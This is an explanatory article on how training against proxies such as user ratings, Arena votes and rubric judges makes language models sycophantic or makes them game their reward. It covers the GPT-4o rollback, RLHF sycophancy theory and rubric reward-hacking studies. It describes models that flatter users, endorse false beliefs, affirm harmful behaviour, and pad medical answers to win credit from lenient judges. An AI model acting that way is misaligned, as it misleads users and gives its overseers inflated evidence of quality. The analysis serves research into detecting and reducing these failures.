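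Users' preference for such answers may also fade. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that leaderboards like the Arena's measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical questions, rather than performance in long tasks with real consequences. A visitor comparing two unfamiliar models may like being praised for an insightful question. Someone who has seen that praise above every answer for a month might vote differently, but the Arena doesn't measure preferences after such long use.

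Even if voters really did prefer the experimental model, that does not justify how Meta used its score. People who downloaded Llama 4 because of its rank got a different model.

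## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and why approval favours agreement

Later in April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. These people were using ChatGPT for their own purposes, whereas the Arena's voters compare anonymous models. OpenAI had used ChatGPT users' ratings in training as well as in testing. The company explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, on 2 May, the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

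About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI trains its chat models with several rewards at once, based on whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The weight given to each reward affects how the model behaves. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also used newer data and changed how the model used its memory of a person's earlier conversations.

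Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are reasonable to train on, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It also saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it in general.

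OpenAI explained the failure slightly differently in its two posts. In the first, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". In the second, it said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model too agreeable.

Suppose the old rewards add up to 0.5 more for an answer that corrects the user than for one that agrees, and each of three changes moves this difference by 0.2 towards agreement. The correcting answer still leads by 0.3 after any one change and by 0.1 after any two, but with all three, the agreeing answer leads by 0.1. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, so it could have caught such a reversal only when it tested the finished model.

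These numbers are invented because OpenAI published none. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no training runs that left out one of the changes. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback is therefore a plausible cause, but we don't know how much of the shift it explains.

### Why the tests missed it

Before a release, OpenAI runs the model on fixed collections of prompts that test mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It also checks for safety risks, mostly direct harm that a malicious user could cause. Staff who specialise in model behaviour spend time talking to the model. Finally, in an A/B test, OpenAI gives a small number of users the new version and compares their ratings, choices between pairs of answers and patterns of use with those for the old version.

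The results on fixed prompts generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

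The update had good scores, but a few testers had a bad feeling about it, so OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor outside check because its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the model had just learned to improve. Adding more users would not have fixed this. OpenAI concluded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals.

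OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It planned to let some volunteers try new versions early and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. The rule about testers' impressions addresses this failure most directly, since their unease was the clearest warning the company had. But the rule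 will be hard to apply, because testers will sometimes dislike a change that is an improvement, and OpenAI did not say how much unease is enough to stop a release.

### From a small preference to a habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a reward makes a model agree more with false beliefs. They start from the usual objective of RLHF, in which β sets the size of the KL penalty. Let k = 1/β, so that a larger k means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation. The policy that maximises this objective then has an exact form:

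new probability of an answer = base probability × exp(k × reward) / Z

Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Now let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The average of A under the new policy, S(k), is the share of answers that agree:

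S(k) = sum of [A × base probability × exp(k × reward)] / Z

To see how this share changes with k, differentiate the fraction. Differentiating exp(k × reward) multiplies each term by its reward, both in the sum on top and in Z. The quotient rule then gives

dS/dk = average of (A × reward) − (average of A) × (average reward),

which is the covariance of agreement and reward. If agreeing answers have above-average rewards, the covariance is positive and stronger optimisation produces more agreement. For a whole set of prompts, the rate of change is the average of their covariances.

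The averages in this formula are over answers from the policy at the current k, so the covariance changes during training. It is the base model's covariance only at k = 0. A developer can estimate that initial covariance before training by scoring a sample of the base model's answers, and so learn whether sycophancy will rise or fall at first.

Suppose a prompt contains a false belief and the base model gives only two answers. The agreeing answer has probability 0.3 and a reward of 1.5, and the correct answer has probability 0.7 and a reward of 1.0. Each unit of k multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(1.5 − 1.0), or about 1.65. The covariance between agreement and reward is p(1 − p) × 0.5, where p is the current share of agreeing answers.

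| Optimisation strength k | Share of answers that agree | Covariance with reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.105 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 41% | 0.121 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 54% | 0.124 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 76% | 0.091 | 1.38 |
| 8 | 96% | 0.020 | 1.48 |

A developer who watched only the last column would see steady improvement while the share of correct answers fell from 70% to 4%. The change is fastest when the model agrees about half the time and slows once few correct answers are left to replace.

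Keeping the best of several answers has a similar effect. In this example, the scorer picks an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the n candidates agrees, which happens with probability 1 − 0.7ⁿ, or 51% for two candidates and 76% for four. The size of the reward gap doesn't affect this probability. If the agreeing answer had a reward of only 1.001, best-of-four selection would still pick it 76% of the time, whereas training with k = 4 would barely raise the share of agreeing answers above 30%.

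If OpenAI adds a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its existing rewards, the covariance of agreement with the total reward is the sum of its covariances with each reward, multiplied by that reward's weight. A main reward that favours correction can outweigh a thumbs reward that favours agreement, but only while its weight is large enough. This fits OpenAI's account that the main reward had been restraining sycophancy until other changes weakened its influence.

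### What the base model contributes

The covariance gives the rate of change at one value of k. For the total change since the start of training, Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement ends up higher than in the base model exactly when A has a positive covariance with exp(k × reward), measured over the base model's answers. This means agreeing answers must be over-represented among those with the highest rewards.

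The effect also requires a base model that sometimes agrees and sometimes doesn't. The total change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the base model's share of agreeing answers, so a model that never endorses a particular falsehood won't learn to do so from this process. Shapira and colleagues say the effect virtually disappears when the base model is confident in its own knowledge.

That is true in the limit, but high confidence may only delay the problem. If the base model in the example agreed 1% of the time instead of 30%, the share would be 7% at k = 4 and 36% at k = 8.

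The direction of the change can also reverse as optimisation gets stronger, because the exponential gives great weight to rare answers with very high rewards. Suppose that half of the base model's answers correct the user, and each gets a reward of 1. Of the agreeing answers, 99% get 0 and 1% get 5. The share of agreeing answers falls from 50% to 40% at k = 0.5, then rises to 48% at k = 1 and 97% at k = 2. A developer who tested for sycophancy after light training would conclude that the reward was reducing it. Shapira and colleagues construct the opposite case, in which rare, excellent corrections eventually outnumber agreeing answers.

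### How much bias it takes in the raters

The reward model learns its rewards from people's choices, so Shapira and colleagues measure how biased those choices are towards agreement. For each comparison between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, which are positive if raters prefer it more than half the time. Their measure of rater bias is the average of these log-odds. If people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model has learned them perfectly, this average equals the mean reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers.

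The difference of 0.5 in the example therefore requires raters to choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. At k = 4, this mild preference raises the model's rate of agreement from 30% to 76%.

Light optimisation can reduce sycophancy even when agreeing answers win most of the comparisons. Suppose raters prefer nine out of ten agreeing answers to the correction 60% of the time, but prefer the tenth, which is terrible, only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of the comparisons, but their average reward is slightly lower than the correction's, because a reward model has to score the terrible answer very low to fit the 1% rate. Sycophancy therefore falls at first, but with these numbers the reduction ends when k reaches about 0.1. By then the terrible answer has become rare, and the policy moves towards the other nine.

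Real choices never fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Shapira and colleagues show that agreeing answers still earn more on average if the rater bias exceeds

ε / [δ(1 − δ)],

where ε is the average error in the reward model's predictions for these pairs, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1 and an average error of three percentage points, the threshold is 0.33, so a bias of 0.5 would be enough.

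Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, even when they don't share the user's belief. Or they might share the belief and mistake a correction for an error. The second cause should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings from independent people, but they did not test this. If they are right, the problem affects ChatGPT's thumbs ratings and the Arena's votes, because people there judge answers to their own prompts.

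### Testing the theory on reward models

Shapira and colleagues then measured how often public reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions with known answers and added pressure from the user. In one version, the user suggests a wrong answer but says they are unsure. In the other, the user objects to the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it.

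The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, so on most prompts the reward models scored the correction higher. The share of prompts where agreement scored higher was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer, and similar across question sets and reward models.

The researchers next used best-of-n selection on answers from an ordinary chat model to test whether these differences predicted the effect of optimisation. Choosing from more candidates made the selected answers more sycophantic on prompts where agreement earned a higher reward, and less sycophantic on the others. The test is stronger because the researchers had measured the reward differences on another model's answers.

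A version of the chat model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic on the full set of prompts. This can happen even if most prompts favoured correction, because the overall change depends on the size of each covariance as well as its sign. A third of the prompts can raise average sycophancy if their reward gaps are large, or if the model was undecided on them and already correct on the rest.

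One weakness of the experiment is that the researchers instructed a model to agree or to correct. A model told to defend a mistake may do so more fluently, or more clumsily, than one that does so unprompted, so the share of prompts with a biased reward could differ from 30 to 40% for spontaneous answers.

### A penalty for agreement

To prevent the increase, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. For a given prompt the penalty is

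λ = (1/k) × log(M₁/M₀), or zero if this is negative,

where M₁ is the average of exp(k × reward) over the base model's agreeing answers and M₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. They prove that this gives the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF policy, in KL divergence, among all those that agree no more often than the base model.

In the example with two answers, λ is 0.5 at every k. The correction lowers the agreeing answer's reward from 1.5 to 1.0, so both answers have the same reward and the agreeing share stays at 30%. The correction does not make the model better than it was, so a base model that endorsed 30% of users' mistakes will continue to do so.

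A separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also give a version that uses one λ for all prompts. This version keeps only the average level of sycophancy steady, so the model could become more sycophantic on some topics as long as it became less so on others.

The correction is hard to apply in practice because the developer needs to know which prompts contain a false belief and which answers endorse it. A penalty on all agreement would punish the model for confirming what a user had got right. An automatic detector may miss subtler kinds of agreement, and training against it could teach the model to exploit those errors. Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction. They cite 2024 experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy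 in best-of-n selection. Those experiments support penalties in general, but they don't show that this one preserves more of the benefits of RLHF.

### Do people reward agreement?

The theory matters only if people prefer agreement, and Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that they do. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary of the result, answers that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to win comparisons, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. This shows that agreement helps when two answers are otherwise alike, but not that people would choose a pleasant falsehood over a correction they could recognise as true.

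Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied how agreement affects the people who receive it, in two preregistered experiments with a total of 1,604 participants. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants in one experiment considered hypothetical disputes in which most people thought the user was in the wrong but GPT-4o took the user's side. In the other, participants talked to a model in real time about a conflict from their own lives.

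People who used a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right in a dispute and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Here the rating is the proxy and the effect on the dispute is the outside check, and the rating improved while the effect on the dispute got worse.

The evidence that the user was wrong is stronger for the hypothetical disputes, where other people had judged them to be. In the live conversations, some participants may have had good reason not to apologise. Both experiments measured what people said they would do, and a person who feels vindicated after one chat might still make up with a friend the following week.

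*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in 2026, covered 11 models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. According to daily.dev's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, a summary of Stanford's announcement, the models endorsed users' positions 49% more often than humans did. This is a relative figure, so if people sided with the user 40% of the time, for example, the models would have done so about 60% of the time. The models also affirmed harmful or illegal behaviour in 47% of cases. Even an instruction to begin with "wait a minute" could reduce the problem, so the models were evidently able to give less agreeable advice.

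These results cast doubt on one of OpenAI's remedies. In its first post, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily instead of immediate reactions. This might help if users come to regret bad advice. But the participants who received sycophantic answers were also more willing to return, so measuring whether people keep using ChatGPT could reward the same behaviour as the thumbs ratings did.

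Cheng and colleagues conclude in the *Science* paper that there has been little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because users prefer it and it drives engagement. The GPT-4o episode is partly evidence against this, because OpenAI withdrew a model that its test users had liked, and user feedback was one of the reasons. People may enjoy agreement in a single answer and still object when they notice that the model agrees with everything.

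### Sycophancy in late 2026

Most of the models in these studies are now old. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 well-known experiments on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to the size of the effect and compared the trend's value in September 2026 with the original effect. They counted a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

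By that standard, 22 of the 50 findings had expired, including six of the eleven about sycophancy and deception. One of the expired findings was that models abandon correct answers when a user challenges them. In the same group, models' tendency to give more praise to something the user has said they like had grown stronger.

The two results are compatible. Developers can check the answer to a factual question, so they can train a model to be confident of it. A confident model seldom gives in to a user who disagrees, so a biased reward has little agreement to amplify. Developers have no such check for the quality of a poem, so a model's praise can follow the user's opinion without failing any test.

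An expired finding can still hold for some models, because the verdict depends on the overall trend. Queen and Zou also reused the original studies' set-ups, which developers have had years to learn about, so some of the improvement may be specific to familiar challenges such as "Are you sure?"

Other tests from the same months found that models still give way on facts when challenged. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a November report by UNESCO and University College London. After 15 models had answered climate questions correctly, the researchers disagreed with them, claimed expertise or offered made-up evidence. All 15 gave up a significant share of their correct answers, mostly at the first objection.

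The report names only two of the 15 models and gives no separate results for any of them, so readers can't tell whether the best current models did as badly as the rest. Illingworth tried the same three kinds of pressure on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using three false claims about climate change, and only ChatGPT gave in. But the test included only one conversation for each combination of chatbot, claim and kind of pressure, or 27 in total, which is too few to rank the chatbots.

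Simply repeating a false statement works less well. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, reports on a study in which a user kept repeating the same false statement, for instance that a square has five sides. Seven models affirmed the statement in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses, depending on the model. Some switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it.

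The climate questions probably produced more agreement because the models were less certain of the answers and because a supposed scientist with evidence is a better reason to reconsider than repetition. Some willingness to reconsider is desirable, since a model that never changed its answer would stay wrong even when a user had found a real mistake. The climate result is worrying because the models had been right and the evidence was invented.

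Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance (quoted in Willison, 2026). The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. The model can rarely check what users say about these subjects. The figures also depend on the criteria of the automatic classifier used, which assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly.

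### Telling warmth from sycophancy

OpenAI's testers noticed a change of tone in the April model but did not identify it as sycophancy, which is a common difficulty. Researchers use the word for accepting false statements, for excessive praise, for taking the user's side in a quarrel and sometimes simply for emotional support. Queen and Zou found that a model can improve on one of these and get worse on another, so a single sycophancy score is not very informative unless readers know which behaviour it covers.

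An answer can be kind without being less accurate. Someone who has misread a medical result may accept a correction more readily if it begins with sympathy. Penalising sympathetic phrases would make such answers colder without making them more accurate.

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, measured how closely models match a user's feelings separately from how independently they judge. They gave nine leading models information about the user, such as personality and preferences, and tested them on advice, moral judgment and debate. With this information, the models generally matched the user's feelings more closely, but whether they also became less independent in their judgments depended on the role they were playing.

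MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (2026) describes how context from long-term conversations can lead a model to mirror a person's views. OpenAI had noticed something similar with memory in some cases, but in its first post it still offered more personalisation as part of the solution. Letting people choose a less gushing personality would deal with the April model's tone, but it might not stop the model from agreeing with them.

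For factual questions, researchers can separate tone from substance by asking the same question with and without the user's opinion. If the answer itself changes, and not just the warmth of the wording, the model is giving way to the user. Personal advice is harder to test because details about the user may be good reasons to change the advice, and there is usually no correct answer to compare it with. A developer could instead describe the same quarrel from each side, keeping the facts the same. If the model tells each person that the other should apologise, it is siding with whoever is asking.

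## Medical and science models trained on rubrics

A thumbs-up rates a whole answer, so a model can earn one by being right or by being pleasant. A rubric scores each criterion separately, which should make being pleasant less useful. Early results were encouraging. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2026) reports that models trained on rubrics scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than models trained on a judge's overall rating. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports that rubric rewards substantially reduced over-optimisation. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the released models whose developers describe using rubric-like criteria.

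In May 2026, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, published *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained medical and science models on rubrics, and the models learned to write long answers that met more of the criteria. But leading language models judged these answers worse than the originals. Three of the researchers had helped develop the method in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

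### Turning a rubric into a reward

Suppose someone has had a cough for three weeks after a cold and asks whether they need antibiotics. An invented rubric for this question might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Says that antibiotics rarely help and explains that a virus is the usual cause | 5 |
| Names at least two warning signs that need a doctor | 3 |
| Advises seeing a doctor if the cough persists | 1 |
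| Contains no medically incorrect statements | 1 |

Once the judge has marked the criteria, the reward is

(weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight.

The formula drops the minus sign from negative weights, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1. Because all the weights in Mahmoud and colleagues' training data were positive, their reward was the share of the total weight that an answer earned.

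A two-sentence answer that meets the first criterion and makes no mistakes scores 6 points out of 10, or 0.6. A longer answer that also lists the warning signs and recommends a doctor, but makes a false claim about cough syrup, scores 0.9. A second false claim would not lower the score, because the answer has already lost that point. Adding three paragraphs on the history of antibiotics would not lower it either, since no criterion deducts points for them.

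The researchers trained with GRPO, sampling 16 answers to each prompt and reinforcing those that scored above the group's average. An answer that covers one more criterion than the others in its group therefore has an advantage, even if it takes many more sentences to do so.

### One model, two judges

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. The prompts came from RubricHub, a collection with rubrics written by language models. In a sample of 500 prompts, the rubrics averaged 26 criteria each.

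For each subject, the researchers trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same. The strong judge costs much more to run, which is partly why developers still use weak ones.

For the outside check, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics. If the training judge's score rises and the outside judges' score does not, the difference must come from how the judges apply the rubrics.

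### Credit that the outside judges reject

A rising reward can reflect better answers or more mistakes by the judge. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues compared saved versions of the model 25 training steps apart on 300 test prompts. They looked only at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge marked as met in the later version but not in the earlier one. Then they calculated

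exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three outside judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

If the judge newly credits criteria worth 10 points and all three outside judges reject 4 points' worth, the rate is 40%.

| Subject and training judge | Agreement with outside judges before training | Criteria credited wrongly before training | Exploitation rate during training |
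|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | 82.9% | 10.3% | 39% → 65% |
| Medicine, strong | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, weak | 75.8% | 19.8% | 63% → 75% |
| Science, strong | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The starting rates are higher than the judges' ordinary error rates because the base model's answers meet few criteria, which makes even a modest number of wrong credits a large share of all credits. If the outside judges accept a quarter of the criteria, roughly as they did for the base model's medical answers, the weak judge wrongly rejects 6.8% of all criteria and wrongly credits 10.3%. It therefore credits 28.5% in total, and 36% of those credits are wrong. The same calculation for the strong judge gives 18%. In the medical run with the strong judge, the share of wrong credits therefore stayed at about the level the judge's ordinary errors would produce,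 with no sign that the model was learning to exploit them.

Under the weak judge, the rate rose well above its starting level. Part of the rise may come from how the rate is measured. When a model runs out of real improvements, the judge's mistakes make up a larger share of its new credits, even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before. A criterion that the judge marks inconsistently can also be counted as newly credited several times.

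The scores are stronger evidence of drift. The weak judge's reward kept rising to the end of training, but the outside judges' score for the same medical answers rose from 25% to 38% of the rubric weight by step 250, then slipped to 36% by step 450. On HealthBench, which uses its own rubrics and a different judge, the model's score peaked at step 200, then lost about a fifth of its gain by step 450. (The paper reports a quarter, but the loss calculated from its listed scores is 19%.) The model trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

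Each setting had only one training run, so small differences may be due to chance. The effect of the weak judge is less likely to be due to chance, because it appeared in both subjects and the medical result recurred with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The outside judges scored the larger models' answers higher, but these models' exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

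The outside judges can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 6,400 criteria and scored their accuracy out of 100, giving equal weight to criteria met and not met. The three outside judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong training judge about 80, and the weak one about 75. The outside judges were therefore no closer to the experts on this test than the strong judge was, so some of the credits they rejected in the runs trained with the strong judge were probably correct. The test used other rubrics and answers from older GPT-4 models, so it is only a rough guide to the judges' accuracy here.

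### Three kinds of mistaken credit

Across the four runs, the researchers collected 53,447 credits that all three outside judges had rejected. They had GPT-5.4 describe the flaw in each one without mentioning its medical or scientific content, then sorted the descriptions into three groups. The examples here are invented.

- **Partial credit (36.0%).** The criterion has several parts and the answer satisfies only some. An answer says that antibiotics rarely help but never mentions viruses, and the judge awards all 5 points.
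- **Credit for something unstated (34.6%).** An answer mentions breathlessness and coughing up blood without saying that they need a doctor. The judge fills in the missing advice.
- **Credit for something similar (29.4%).** The criterion asks for the statement that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy. The answer says only that blood volume rises, and the judge accepts it.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. Clearer instructions might not help much, because the judges' prompt already told them to mark a criterion as met only if the answer satisfied every part of it, and the most common error was still giving credit for partly met criteria.

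These proportions depend on how GPT-5.4 assessed the errors. It was one of the three judges whose rejections defined them, and its instructions were based on the assumption that the training judge had been wrong.

The two training judges differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which habits a model learns to exploit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this directly by building a known bias into the reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen trait. The traits were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. In six of eight runs the model learned to produce the trait, while the ordinary score levelled off or fell.

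Training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bonus, but lowered it to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise. The models took between 68 and 478 steps to start exploiting the bonus, and they started sooner when the rewarded trait already tended to appear in good answers. If length behaves like these traits, a model should start exploiting a judge's preference for length early, since thorough answers are usually longer.

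### Better by the rubric and worse without it

Even a perfectly accurate judge would reward the wrong answers if the rubric left out something important. To check for this problem, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the base model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the final medical model from the strong judge's run. The three outside judges compared each pair of answers once with the rubric and once without it.

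With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the base model on 78.4%. Leaving out ties, the majority verdict switched from the trained model to the base model on 304 of 432 prompts. The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
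| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All three judges found that completeness had improved and overall quality had fallen. Training with the strong judge reduced the loss of quality. With the weak judge, overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. The science model trained with the strong judge lost only 0.31 points, but it still won only 37.6% of its comparisons with the base model.

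The judges had no rubric for the particular question, but their general instructions favoured short answers. They were to look for padding, count false claims, and score an answer that listed many items and got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. Most readers would agree with that ranking, but someone who wanted a thorough overview might have chosen differently.

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the wording of such instructions can matter. One of the paper's experimental rewards produced medical answers averaging 6,699 characters, almost three times the base model's length. The judge preferred these answers to the base model's 14.3% of the time under Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, and 65.2% of the time under a different set. Ryu and colleagues did not report results under the second set for a model trained on the standard rubric reward.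 The 78.4% preference for the base model may therefore depend heavily on one prompt. No doctors or patients compared the answers.

### What the rubrics asked for

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the models became wordier because the rubrics mostly rewarded them for including things. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check. Presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, made up 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which reward it for avoiding something, made up 8.6%, and the remaining 1.1% fitted neither group.

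Specific factual statements made up almost half the weight, lists of items 18%, style and formatting 11%, and safety disclaimers 8%. A rubric writer can list facts that a good answer should contain much more easily than every way an answer could ramble or mislead.

During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. The share met for safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Multiplying these changes by the weights gives a gain of 13.4 points out of 100 from presence criteria and a loss of 0.2 from absence criteria. Even if the model had failed every absence criterion, it would have lost only 4.4 points, about a third of what it gained from presence criteria.

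The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Under the weak judge, medical answers became 4.1 times as long and science answers 2.4 times as long. Under the strong judge, science answers became 1.6 times as long.

Longer answers also contained more factual claims and more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each answer only with earlier and later answers to the same prompt. Comparing different prompts would be misleading, because answers to hard questions meet fewer criteria and contain more errors. The number of presence criteria met correlated with the number of claims (0.44) and the number of false claims (0.20), but had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false (−0.01).

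The model therefore seems to have made more false claims mainly because it made more claims. If one claim in ten is false, an answer with 20 claims contains two errors and an answer with 50 contains five. This may also explain much of the fall in factual correctness, since the judges' scale depended on the number of false claims, not their share. A patient who can't tell which claims are false is still worse off with the extra errors.

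When the same trained model answered HealthBench questions, the overall rating that judges gave it without a rubric fell by only 0.24 points. The reason may be that its answers grew less on these questions, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues point instead to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. That explanation is less likely, because the model had not trained on those rubrics and the judges did not see them.

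The model's raw HealthBench score rose by 9.6 points. The extra text would account for 8.2 of those points at OpenAI's length-correction rate for that benchmark, though that rate may not suit this model.

### Changing the weights

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that all of this evidence on the cause is correlational. Length, completeness and false claims all rose during training, so they would be correlated even if the balance of the rubrics did not cause the increases. The researchers suggested changing the weights as a next step.

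Ryu and colleagues, at KAIST and Carnegie Mellon, published such a test in October 2026. They used the same base model and rubric collection but a different training judge. They raised the weight of the absence criteria and also tried adding two general criteria to every rubric, one requiring that every part of the answer be necessary and the other that every claim be correct.

They also tried a reward that measures precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. A judge decides whether a sentence is necessary by checking which criteria it helps to meet, and sentences that repeat the same point share the credit. The reward combines precision with coverage, the share of the rubric weight the answer earns:

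2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage).

An answer needs both high coverage and high precision to score well on this formula. One with 90% coverage and 10% precision scores only 0.18. The table gives results for medicine, with GPT-5.4 as the outside judge.

| Training reward | Coverage | Precision | Wins against base model | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
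| Standard rubric reward | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on absence criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Coverage combined with precision | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The standard reward did even worse here than in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. The model trained on it wrote answers about as long as the 2,000-token limit allowed. Asked whether allergies can cause a cough, it gave a reasonable answer and signed off as Qwen. It then added a note and signed off again, started a more detailed answer, signed off a third time and began a section on medicines. The printed answer recommends the same three antihistamines four times before it breaks off. Each restatement gave the model another chance to meet a criterion, and repetition barely lowered its score.

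A science example shows how extra text can introduce mistakes. A model had to calculate the work done by a force on a particle moving around a circle. It correctly calculated 2π, then added a check in which it wrongly described the force as conservative, which would make the work zero. It kept the correct answer but left the contradiction in.

Giving absence criteria more weight made little difference, so the balance of weights can't be the whole explanation. A language model chose the new weights, and a larger increase might have done more. But once an answer has failed a yes-or-no criterion against padding, adding another useless paragraph brings no further penalty. Precision falls with every useless sentence, which probably explains why including precision worked so much better.

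The 68.0% win rate calls for some caution because the precision reward and the outside judge's instructions both penalise padding and false claims. However, the same model won 84.8% of its comparisons under the other set of instructions.

How a reward combines the criteria also matters. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) reports that medical answers grew about twice as long when the developers added up separate marks as when the judge gave one overall score from the same rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also argues that adding up criteria makes answers less appropriate as their rubric scores rise.

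### A warning signal from the model's own probabilities

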